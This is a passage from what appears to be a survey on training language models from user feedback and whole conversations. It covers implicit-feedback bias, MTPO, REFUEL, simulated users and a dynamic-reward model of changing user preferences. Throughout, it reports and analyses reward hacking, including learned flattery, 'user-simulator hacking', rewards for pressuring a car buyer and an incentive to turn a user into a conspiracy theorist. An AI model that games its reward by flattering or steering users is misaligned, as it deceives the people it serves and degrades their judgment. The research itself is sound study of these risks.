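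The correction methods have one advantage over scores, at least as these two teams tested them on real conversations. The model in training couldn't gain anything by provoking a particular reaction, because the users were answering other models. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on replies by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's. The drawback is that some complaints may not fit the reply they are now attached to.

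In live training, the model's replies help produce the messages that train it. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system in which users' devices send their conversations to a training server while the model is in use. The system extracts a verdict on the reply (the evaluative signal) and a correction (the directive signal) from each follow-up message. The evaluative signal can reinforce a reply for its effect on the user's mood.

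### How much a follow-up reveals

Reactions are a biased sample of what users think, because most people don't react at all. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes this bias for copying a reply, and liking or sharing works the same way. Users copy a reply only if they like it and also act on that, so a missing copy doesn't mean they disliked it. Suppose 80% of people like a factual answer but only 5% of those copy it, while 40% like a joke and 20% of those copy it. The answer gets copied 4% of the time and the joke 8%. A reward model that treats a missing copy as dislike will rank the joke higher, although half as many people liked it. Heart reactions have the same problem if people give them more readily for a goodbye than for a correct answer.

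Written feedback contains more information than whether the user was satisfied, but researchers disagree about how useful it is. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether using the content of users' feedback improves a model more than using only whether the feedback was positive or negative. The content helped on MTBench's short questions but not on WildBench's longer, more complex ones.

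Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful and that the problem lies in how it is evaluated. They took strong answers to 500 hard questions and planted errors of four kinds, such as removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer with or without simulated feedback. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the answers without feedback and 95.6% with feedback that explained the fix. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 42.7% to 77.9%.

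In a smaller test, less detailed feedback helped Qwen3-8B less. Its repair rate rose by about 32 points when the feedback explained the fix, about 17 when it pointed out the problem, and about 10 when it said only that the answer was wrong. A method that reduces a message to a single number therefore discards much of the information that could have improved the reply.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the evaluation problem by looking only at cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed an error when revising with feedback but not when revising without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, compared the two revisions and picked the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. On feedback from real conversations, the figure was 34%. The judge tended to favour improvements in style, and it did worst on errors that models couldn't find unaided.

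The result with planted errors is fairly convincing, because the researchers knew what the errors were and human checks agreed well with the automatic ones. For real conversations, the automatic check tested only whether the revision addressed the complaint, and it agreed poorly with human annotators. It also favours revisions written with knowledge of the complaint, even if the complaint was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised replies but didn't train a model, so their work shows that follow-ups contain useful information, but not how much of it a model would learn through training.

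### Learning from thanks

Misreading a user's reaction does more damage when a model keeps training on the results. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports 127 runs, lasting up to a year, in which small models worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In most runs, a 0.6-billion-parameter model shopped for simulated customers in an online store. When it trained on the true outcomes, its score on a fixed test rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

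Kongsilp then replaced the true outcome with a score from a separate model that read only the request and the customer's reaction. When the customers behaved more like real people, three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 points after the first night, because some customers were polite even when the assistant had failed. One customer who wanted loafers got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. The scoring model gave that reaction the highest possible score, so the shopping model trained on its own failure. Each of the three runs trained on one to three such conversations that night.

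A stricter reader, which first checked whether the message gave a clear verdict, mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%. With this reader, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 points after two weeks. By day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22, even though very few of the attempts they learned from were failures. They were learning from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more for runs that used the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know why their scores fell, and notes that the small number of attempts may not fully explain it, since earlier runs that learned from even fewer had kept their scores up for two weeks.

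Interpreting users' messages more accurately can't help when users don't know whether the agent did the task correctly. In a second setting, the models worked in customer service, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had correctly changed the booking or refunded the order. The reader interpreted their thanks accurately, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Trained on these rewards, a model with 1.7 billion parameters dropped from 23% to 4% of test tasks completed in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so the misplaced thanks explain only part of the drop.

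These were very small models with simulated users, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase. The collapse may look different in a large assistant. But users can thank a model of any size for help that failed in ways they haven't seen. The presenter who thanks a chatbot for its advice the night before the talk can't yet tell whether it worked, and neither could those customers. In such cases, a reward based on thanks can go wrong even if the model doesn't manipulate anyone, and a model that did learn to manipulate would get the same reward.

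One remedy is to judge success by something other than the user's reaction. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) does this for agents that complete tasks in conversation with a simulated user. The user's next message helps show which part of the agent's work went well or badly, and a program checks at the end whether the agent completed the task. Compared with rewarding the final outcome alone, this raised average scores across nine task domains at both model sizes tested. The gains were concentrated in telecom support, where users' messages contained a lot of feedback, and scores fell in some other domains.

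## Training on whole conversations

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two chatbot replies to a user who asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. The first reply is a function that looks finished but also removes punctuation and common words, without checking whether the user wants that. The second asks how the function should split the text and handle errors. A language model judging helpfulness scored the first reply higher. When the conversation continued for two or three more turns before scoring, the second reply scored much higher, because the user's answer led to a function that passed every test.

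Multi-turn training can credit a clarifying question for the success it leads to later, and so can looking only a few turns ahead. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) uses a simulated user, who answers the question before the model gives its final answer. The method then prefers whichever first reply led to the answer that user expected. A direct answer wins ties, so the model doesn't learn to ask needless questions. Similarly, when a teacher spends the first turn finding out how a student likes to learn, any benefit to the student's learning comes in later turns.

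Developers also have a reason to train on whole conversations that has little to do with delayed rewards. Gao and colleagues point out that training on recorded conversations gives a chat model no practice at continuing from its own earlier replies, including its mistakes. Live conversations provide that practice, so a gain from multi-turn training may come from the practice rather than the longer horizon.

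### Comparing two complete conversations

In Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which Shani and colleagues introduced, the policy holds two complete conversations from the same starting point. A preference model then estimates the probability that a judge would prefer the first. This estimate is the only feedback, so individual replies receive no score.

The goal is a policy whose conversations win at least half the time against those of any other policy, called a Nash equilibrium. This goal allows for circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. RLHF rules these out because it uses single scores.

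To carry the final preference back to earlier turns, MTPO estimates a value for each reply:

Q(x_h, y_h) = E[ P(finished conversation is preferred to a rival) − α · drift ]

Here x_h is the conversation up to turn h, y_h is the reply, and the average is over the ways the conversation might continue. The drift term measures how far the policy departs from the starting model from turn h onwards, and α sets its weight. If the teacher asks "How do you like to learn?", the value of that question is the chance that the resulting lesson beats a rival lesson, minus the weighted drift term. The current policy also generates the rival lesson from the beginning, so it has to beat lessons that took a different course from the first turn.

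The update then favours replies with high values:

π_new(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^{αη} · π(y | x)^{1−αη} · e^{ηQ(x, y)}

The first factor keeps the new policy close to the starting model μ, the second keeps it close to the current policy π, and the third raises the probability of valuable replies by an amount that depends on the step size η. Suppose μ and π are each equally likely to ask the question or to lecture, asking has a value of 0.6 and lecturing 0.4, and η is 2. The update raises the probability of asking from 50% to about 60%.

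Shani and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to the equilibrium if the algorithm stores a separate probability for every reply in every situation. No language model can do that, so they trained a second network to predict the value at each turn. Training reinforces a reply when the conversation turns out better than that network predicted.

The tests of MTPO used simulated lessons in which the teacher doesn't know at the start how the student likes to learn, such as through discussions rather than lectures. For the single-turn baseline, a judge chose between two replies at the same point in a lesson, with instructions to consider their effect on the whole conversation. With models of 3 billion parameters, Gemini Ultra chose the lessons of the best MTPO variant over the baseline's in 95% of comparisons. Multi-turn RLHF, which learns from one score at the end of each lesson,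 beat the baseline in 82%. With models of 770 million parameters, the figures were 72% for MTPO and 55% for multi-turn RLHF.

Shani and colleagues also built a baseline whose judge was given the rest of the lesson after each of the two replies. The best MTPO variant still won 63% of comparisons against this baseline, only slightly less than the 65% it won against the first baseline under the same, smaller judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's labels go out of date as the policy changes. If so, labels that reflect later effects bring little benefit without new conversations from the current policy.

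These gains are large, but the models were small and the judges were all language models. Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences used in training, so its judgments mainly show that MTPO learned to match those preferences.

### Two continuations from one point

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, does without the second network, which takes a lot of memory and can make training unstable. The policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn and writes two different replies, y and y′. It continues each version to the end, and an existing reward model scores both finished conversations, c and c′. Training then minimises:

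( (1/η) · [ log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x)) ] − [ r(c) − r(c′) ] )²

π_t is the policy before the update. The first square bracket measures how much the update favours y over y′, and the second is the difference in final scores. Training makes the two match, up to the constant η. In the earlier example, the conversation with the flattered presenter scored 1.5 in total and the one with the honest reply 1.2. With η at 1, the update multiplies the odds of flattery by e^0.3, or about 1.35. A single pair of conversations may differ by luck, but over many pairs the average difference is correct.

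In the main test, Llama 3.1 70B played the user in conversations of up to five turns, and GPT-4 compared the replies of the trained 8-billion-parameter model with those of the original. The single-turn baselines applied the same kind of regression only to the last reply. The table shows the share of comparisons that each trained model won.

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
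|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply only, recorded histories | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Last reply only, the model's own histories | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

About half of the five-point gain came from training on the model's own conversation histories. The rest came from rewarding earlier replies for how the conversation ended. Single-turn training on recorded histories did best on the first turn and worst on the last, as one would expect from a model never trained to continue from its own replies.

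Gao and colleagues also ran a version in which the user's questions came from a dataset and didn't change in response to the model. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the original model on one dataset and 82.8% on another, while last-reply training on the model's own histories won 73.4% and 80.2%. Since the model couldn't influence the user's messages, at least some of the benefit of multi-turn training must have come from earlier replies that set up better later ones, or simply from training on more of the turns.

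### Sampling a few turns ahead

Wu and colleagues score each candidate reply by sampling what might happen next. For a reply m to a user whose goal is g, the reward is:

MR(m) = E[ R(conversation so far + m + sampled future | g) ]

They sample three futures of up to two further turns, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and average the results. The score R of each conversation has three parts:

R = match with a reference solution − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judged interactivity

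The first part measures success at the task, such as a correct answer to a math problem. The second is a penalty for making the user read and write a lot, and the constant λ sets its size. The third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation is.

For document editing, Wu and colleagues also trained models with immediate rewards, including one whose reward had the same components but didn't look ahead. The models trained to look ahead produced documents closer to the reference, used fewer tokens and scored higher on interactivity. The paper's larger headline gains are over untrained models, so they don't isolate the effect of looking ahead. In mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B solved 16.5% of problems after training, compared with 12.5% when it was only prompted to ask questions.

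Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Others found that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

Training also made the model ask questions when it didn't need to. On a test of questions about short stories, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. The interactivity score may be partly responsible, because the judge is told to give the top mark only to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions.

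### Scoring a group of conversations

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), described earlier for single replies, also works for whole conversations. The policy has several conversations about the same task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. *UserRL* tries this in eight environments, including travel booking, guessing games and persuasion. It treats how to score a conversation and how to divide the credit among its turns as separate questions.

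One conversation score is the sum of the rewards from all the turns. The other is the discounted reward-to-go from the first turn, which is higher for conversations that make progress early. With an 8-billion-parameter model and equal credit for every turn, the discounted score raised the average result from 0.508 to 0.565. Dividing the credit more finely, by giving each turn its own reward-to-go, didn't help and reached 0.554.

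UserRL's training collapsed when each turn got only its own reward. In a guessing game, a good question narrows down the answer, but the reward comes only when the model guesses correctly, so most turns have a reward of zero. The experiment isn't a clean test of a horizon of one, because UserRL subtracts the group's average score for a whole conversation from the reward of each turn, which makes nearly every turn look worse than average.

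### Counting the user's effort

A model with a long horizon could also learn to keep asking questions, since the user bears the cost of answering them. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, include this cost in the reward:

R = task score − 0.01 × effort

effort = 0.5 · (turns used) + 0.1 · (user's tokens) + 0.4 · (assistant's visible tokens)

Each quantity in brackets is a fraction of a fixed allowance. In mathematics, the task score is whether the final answer is correct; in coding, the share of tests the program passes; and in writing, the overlap with a reference document. A conversation that used up every allowance would lose only 0.01. But GRPO compares conversations within a group, so if all of them solve the problem, the effort term alone determines which ones training reinforces.

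Their assistant can ask a question, submit its latest draft or write a new one. After writing a draft, it predicts how the user would reply, and if the predicted reply is a complaint, it revises the draft before showing it. The assistant is trained to predict the simulated user's actual replies. For drafts the user never saw, the researchers ask the simulated user afterwards how it would have replied.

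This assistant solved 79.6% of the mathematics problems, against 74.1% for a model trained with plain GRPO on the same reward and 69.1% for the untrained model. In coding, the three scores were 51.1, 48.9 and 34.0. The plain GRPO model also had a whole-conversation reward, so the gap between the two trained models measures the benefit of predicting replies, not of a longer horizon. Without the effort term, the assistant scored slightly higher but wrote 15% to 61% more text, and every writing conversation ran to the six-turn limit.

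Asking questions was useful only for some tasks. By the end of training, the assistant never asked questions in mathematics, where the problem is fully stated, and rarely asked them in coding, but they made up about a third of its actions in writing. When Zeng and colleagues added a term that kept all three actions in regular use, the assistant asked more often and its task scores fell in all three areas. This is a good reason to reward the result of a question rather than the question itself.

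### What the reward measures

These algorithms will maximise whatever reward the developer assigns to a conversation. The general objective in the survey by Li and colleagues adds up the utility of each turn. Their examples of utilities include factual correctness and user satisfaction, which create different incentives.

Suppose a developer rewards the model for the conversation with the nervous presenter only if the final version has at most ten slides. Flattery then raises the reward only if it somehow gets the presenter to cut slides. If the reward is instead the presenter's rating at the end, flattery in the first turn can raise it by keeping the presenter cheerful until then.

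However, a factual check doesn't guarantee that the reward serves the user. Shani and colleagues also trained a model to act as a car dealer, and its reward was the sale price, which a program extracted from the conversation. The model therefore earned more reward when the customer paid more. In one UserRL environment, the reward is the change in the user's attitude to a claim. The 4-billion-parameter model's score in that environment rose from 0.40 before training to between 0.45 and 0.58, depending on how training divided the credit.

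| Reward | What raises it | How influencing the user could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues, lessons | A judge prefers the whole lesson | The student sounds more engaged |
| Shani and colleagues, car sales | A higher price | The customer agrees to pay more |
| Gao and colleagues | A reward model scores the conversation higher | The user moves on to topics that score well |
| Wu and colleagues | A better solution, less text, more interactivity | The user seems more involved |
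| UserRL, persuasion | The user's attitude changes | Influence is the task |
| Zeng and colleagues | A correct or closely matching result, less effort | The user stops replying sooner |

The lessons are a less obvious case. The judge's instructions describe a good lesson by qualities such as enthusiasm and active participation, not by whether the student understood the topic. A teacher could therefore win these comparisons even if the student learned nothing.

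The effect of Zeng and colleagues' method also depends heavily on the reward. An assistant that revises each draft until it predicts a satisfied reply could easily learn to flatter. Their task score limits this, because a wrong answer gets no reward even if the user is pleased. If the reward were a satisfaction rating instead, the same method would lead the assistant to tell users whatever they most want to hear.

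### Noisy credit, collapse and cost

A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which replies were responsible for it. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a common version of GRPO that copies the final reward to every turn, then subtracts the average over all the turns in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose one conversation succeeds in two turns, with a reward of 1, and another fails after six, with a reward of 0. The average over the eight turns is 0.25. Every reply in the successful conversation gets a credit of about +1.73, and every reply in the failed one gets about −0.58, even a reply that asked an excellent question.

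Intermediate rewards can make the credit more precise. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) gives this formula for turn k of a conversation with K turns:

A_k = a_k + a_{k+1} + … + a_{K−1} + a_outcome

The outcome is 1 if the final state of a database matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Each advantage *a* is computed by comparing one reward with the corresponding rewards in the rest of the group. An early mistake therefore no longer counts against a good later reply, although the outcome term still applies to every turn.

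Such rewards can also come from the user's reactions. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, these rewards raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

Multi-turn training can also fail. The model that Zeng and colleagues trained with plain GRPO ended every writing conversation after its first draft, so it never used the feedback it was supposed to learn from. UserRL's models stopped improving early unless they had first learned to imitate example conversations. Williams and colleagues' attempts to train over ten steps failed.

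Producing the conversations is the largest practical cost. Single-turn training needs one reply and one score, whereas Wu and colleagues' method needs up to six further exchanges with a simulated user to score each candidate reply. Each training step in UserRL runs eight conversations of up to 16 turns for each of 128 tasks, or as many as 16,384 exchanges. UserRL used an open model, Qwen3-32B, as the simulated user because a stronger one would have cost too much, although training with GPT-4o in that role generally gave better results.

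A stronger model doesn't necessarily make the simulated user more realistic. Phan and colleagues found that the same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people but in 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the customer.

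## Simulated users as training partners

The gap of about 20 percentage points that Phan and colleagues found between real and simulated customers also matters for training, because simulated users help produce the conversations a model learns from. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a simulator's two jobs: writing the user's next message and evaluating the model. In the notation used earlier, the messages supply the user's terms in the probability of a conversation, such as P(u₂ | x₁, y₁), and the evaluations supply the rewards, r_t.

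One language model can both play the user and score the assistant, or the developer can give these jobs to separate models. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used one model to play the user and two others to score the finished conversation in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that does both jobs in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. It privately rates each reply from 1 to 5 before writing the next message, and the assistant's reward is the average of those ratings.

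### Learning the simulator's quirks

Training rewards replies that work on the simulator, whether or not people would like them. If a simulated user thanks the assistant for any reply with a bulleted list, and thanks raise the score, the policy will learn to write lists. Errors in the simulated user's messages matter even when another model gives the score. For example, if the simulated user never objects, the policy gets no practice at handling objections.

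This problem predates chat models. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained a flight-booking system against a simple user model whose responses depended only on the system's last action. The system scored 129.9 with that user model, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-built system. It scored only 62.9 with a better user model that also represented the caller's goal and memory.

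*LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking" and reports it in agents trained with a language model as the user. The experiment varied the simulator's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. With a predictable, low-temperature user, the agent's training reward climbed higher, but its performance got worse when GPT-4.1 played the user. With a more varied user, the agent received less reward during training but eventually did better with GPT-4.1.

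### How role-played users differ from people

Most simulated users are chat models playing a role, and their training as helpful assistants affects how they play it. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they changed course without complaining. They also gave higher ratings than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings exceeding people's by 18% of the scale.

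Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same experiment on real people and simulated copies of them. They invited back people who had rated chat models two years earlier, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, took part. Each participant talked to four Llama models side by side without knowing which was which. One was the standard model, one had a description of the participant in its prompt, one had been fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings, and one had been fine-tuned to the individual. Participants completed four rounds, one each on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing, and ranked the models after each round.

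GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographics and what they had written about their values and the AI behaviour they wanted. The simulated participants held their own conversations with the four models and ranked them.

In aggregate, the simulated participants ranked the models in the same order as the people did, but they were much worse at predicting individual preferences. A simulated participant picked its counterpart's favourite model 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. The simulated participants also favoured the first model listed in their prompt, choosing it 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%.

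The conversations themselves differed more. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score users' messages for sycophancy from 1 to 10, counting excessive praise of the assistant, unwarranted agreement and requests for validation. Human users averaged 1.18, and about 90% of them scored 1. Simulated users averaged 3.41. They were more sycophantic than the models they spoke to, while human users were less sycophantic than theirs. Simulated users also treated the assistant more like a friend (4.43 against 2.22).

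Kirk and colleagues then asked whether each side's behaviour predicted the other's. They took conversations with at least three user messages, scored every message separately and fitted equations of this form, with adjustments for the participant and the conversation:

model's score = a · (model's previous score) + b · (user's previous score)

A positive b means that a more sycophantic user message tends to precede a more sycophantic reply. A matching equation predicts the user's score from the model's. The table gives the coefficients on the other party's previous score.

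| Behaviour and direction | Human users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, model to user | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| Sycophancy, user to model | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, model to user | +0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| Relationship-seeking, user to model | +0.139 | −0.084 |

When people talked with the model, flattery from either one predicted more flattery from the other, but with simulated users, the model became slightly less sycophantic after the user became more sycophantic. Simulated users' friendliness depended mostly on how friendly they had already been and hardly at all on what the model did.

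These are correlations between neighbouring messages, and since so few people were sycophantic, the human figures probably depend on a minority of conversations. Averaged over whole conversations, the models' replies were 0.41 points more sycophantic with simulated users than with people, so the negative coefficient doesn't mean that simulated users made the models more honest. Kirk and colleagues point out that prompting GPT-4o with a profile is a fairly naive method, and that newer simulators may do better.

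### Training the user on human behaviour

An alternative to role-play is to fine-tune a language model on the human side of recorded conversations. The training increases

Σ_t log P(u_{t+1} | conversation so far)

so that the messages real users wrote become more likely. Suh and colleagues did this with WildChat and then ran a direct test of whether it matters. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks over at least five turns.

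People preferred the assistant trained with a role-played user to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator in 58.1%. In simulation, however, training with the role-played user had raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it was tested with that same user. When it was tested with the fine-tuned simulator, its score was 60.9 before training and 72.9 after. Using a larger model for the role-play brought no significant gain, while a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

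Naous and colleagues also trained on WildChat and, like the earlier teams, found little praise in it: 1.26% of follow-up messages praised the assistant, while 14.15% criticised it. Their simulator's private ratings are harder to ground in human data, because WildChat users didn't leave ratings, so the team used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer them from the conversations. When they compared the simulator's ratings with scores people had given in another dataset, the rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For prompted simulators, it was 0.24 to 0.34.

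Even so, an assistant trained on these private ratings did about as well on a test of real users' requests as one trained with a separate judge, and its training took less than half the computation. This is a good reason for developers to use one model as both simulated user and judge, but that model's blind spots then affect both the user's reactions and the reward.

To build the simulator for *MIMESIS*, Phan and colleagues first trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to write users' messages. Conversation logs rarely record why somebody wrote a message, so the researchers added data from people who had reported their reasons for writing and their reactions to the replies. The simulator learned from this data to write a private thought before each message.

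Next, they used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 behaviours found in the same data, including judging replies by unstated criteria, gradually changing the requirements and refusing to cooperate with clarifying questions. In customer-service scenarios, the simulator earned reward for showing the chosen behaviour naturally, at a suitable moment and without contradicting the facts of the case, and lost reward for describing the behaviour instead.

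The larger version of the simulator scored 94.0 on a test of how closely simulated conversations follow recorded human ones, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. Most of its advantage came from pacing and from how the simulated users gave out information. Purpose-built simulators, including those from other teams, also made customer service about as hard for the agent as real customers do. The agent's success rate with them was within 10.3 points of its rate with real customers, while the gap was at least 14.9 points for every off-the-shelf model.

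Phan and colleagues then trained one agent with the *MIMESIS* simulator as the user and another with GPT-5.5. They tested both in eight environments with nine other simulators. The first agent scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.54 against 26.10. Adding the coaching notes described earlier raised the average to 31.09.

The results show that the training transfers to other simulated users, but no people tested these agents, so the evidence is weaker than Suh and colleagues' human study. The reward came from the task rather than the simulator's satisfaction, so the agent had less to gain by pleasing the simulator. The behaviours that Phan and colleagues describe make a user harder to serve, but a simulator could reproduce all of them and still respond to flattery or pressure quite differently from a person.

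### Swapping the simulator

Another way to check a simulator is to replace it and see whether the results change. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) does this with its sycophancy benchmark of 500 five-turn scenarios. The simulator receives a description of the user, a texting style and a plan for what to raise in each turn, and it adapts the plan to the assistant's replies. A judge model separately scores sycophancy, such as giving way without new evidence or offering undeserved praise, and "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging the user's feelings accurately and leaving decisions to them.

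They ran 100 scenarios for each measure with three assistants and three simulators. The table shows how often each assistant failed.

| Assistant | Measure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Gemma-4-26B as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sycophancy | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophancy | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| GLM 5.3 | Sycophancy | 57% | 62% | 64% |
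| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Validation | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Validation | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | Validation | 10% | 12% | 31% |

The differences in sycophancy rates could be due to chance, but validation failures rose steeply with stronger simulators. To find out why, Pulipaka and colleagues examined 28 scenarios that the DeepSeek assistant passed with the weakest simulator and failed with the strongest, GPT-6 Astra. Astra raised the personal stakes, returned to hurt feelings over several turns and pushed for blunt verdicts on other people. The weakest simulator asked tidier, more analytical questions, which a detached assistant could answer without failing.

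The steady sycophancy rates are somewhat reassuring, but all three simulators worked from the same plans, which specify the pressure the simulated user applies. The simulators can also agree with one another and still differ from people. The two measures aren't perfectly comparable, because the assistants were told to prioritise accuracy in the validation scenarios but not in the others. For research on vulnerable users, the unstable measure is more worrying because it depended on how the simulated user expressed distress.

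### Which way the errors cut

A simulated user that is too easily pleased may overstate the reward for manipulation. In the earlier example, the flattered presenter's next turn scored 0.9, and two-turn training favoured flattery with a gradient of +0.075. If a real presenter's next turn would score only 0.5 after the same flattery, the correct gradient would be 0.25 × (1.1 − 1.2) = −0.025, so training with the simulated presenter would teach flattery that training with people would discourage.

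But a simulated user who is pleased by everything has the opposite effect. If the presenter's next turn also scores 0.9 after the honest reply, honesty totals 1.6 and flattery 1.5, so the gradient is again −0.025. The incentive to flatter depends on how much more the user likes flattery than honesty, not on how cheerful the user is in general. In *PRISM-X*, more sycophantic models had higher odds of being ranked first, by about the same amount with people and with simulated users, so the simulated users' rankings didn't clearly exaggerate the reward for flattery. They did understate the reward for relationship-seeking, or acting like a friend, which helped a model's ranking with people but not with simulated users.

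Simulated users may also put up with too much. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that common set-ups fix the user's willingness to pursue the goal in advance, so the user cannot decline it. A real car buyer who feels pressured can leave the showroom. If the simulated buyer can't, training will make pressure look more effective than it is, because the dealer never loses a customer by applying it.

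Slower forms of manipulation are easier to miss. Suh and colleagues' training conversations stop after at most five turns, and a simulated presenter never has to give the talk. Unless the developer adds a memory, the next conversation starts with a new user who has no mood carried over from the last one, no regrets about earlier advice and no growing habit of consulting the chatbot before anyone else. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise say that their benchmark doesn't cover relationships spanning many sessions. This kind of training doesn't reward a model for making someone dependent over several months, but it also doesn't penalize a habit that pleases simulated users within five turns and later makes real users dependent.

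## How the length of the horizon changes the incentive to influence people

If a model's habit pleases users within five turns but makes them dependent later, training on longer conversations might penalise it or reward it even more. This depends partly on whether users' standards change. Someone who has heard for weeks that their slides are excellent may come to find frank criticism rude, and then rate an honest reply lower than they once would have.

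Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that this doesn't happen. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they evaluate the system. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

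M = ⟨S, C, A, T, R_c⟩

S is the set of external states, such as the conversation so far. C is the set of cognitive states, and A is the set of actions, such as possible replies. T(s′, c′ | s, c, a) is the probability that action a changes the external state from s to s′ and the person's cognitive state from c to c′. R_c(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state c would give that step. The same person can therefore score the same step differently depending on their cognitive state, which the system's actions help determine.

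A developer then has to choose which version of the person does the scoring. One natural choice is the person as they are at each step:

U_RT = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{c_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here H is the horizon. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, as would a chatbot trained over whole conversations on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for every reply.

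### Influence compared with doing nothing

People change their minds without any help from a machine, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use a policy that always does nothing, π_noop. A policy π influences the person if it changes the likely course of their cognitive states:

P(c₀, …, c_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(c₀, …, c_{H−1} | π_noop)

An objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every policy that maximises it changes the person's natural course. If even one of those policies leaves that course unchanged, there is no incentive in this sense.

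This definition is broad enough to include side effects that training wasn't meant to produce. It also includes help, since a good tutor changes what a student believes and perhaps enjoys. The definition is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it isn't clear what doing nothing means for a system whose job is to answer. And an incentive describes only the best policies, which training may never find.

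### Two examples that point in opposite directions

In the first example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his old self. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

| Who scores | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | 10 | −100 |
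| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts as his original self, so the first conspiracy theory earns −100 and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, constant influence earns 100H − 200, while doing nothing earns 10H. With a horizon of two, influence earns 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. With a horizon of three, it earns 100, compared with 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. From a horizon of three onwards, the best policy is therefore to convert Bob immediately, although the original Bob would not want to see this material even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

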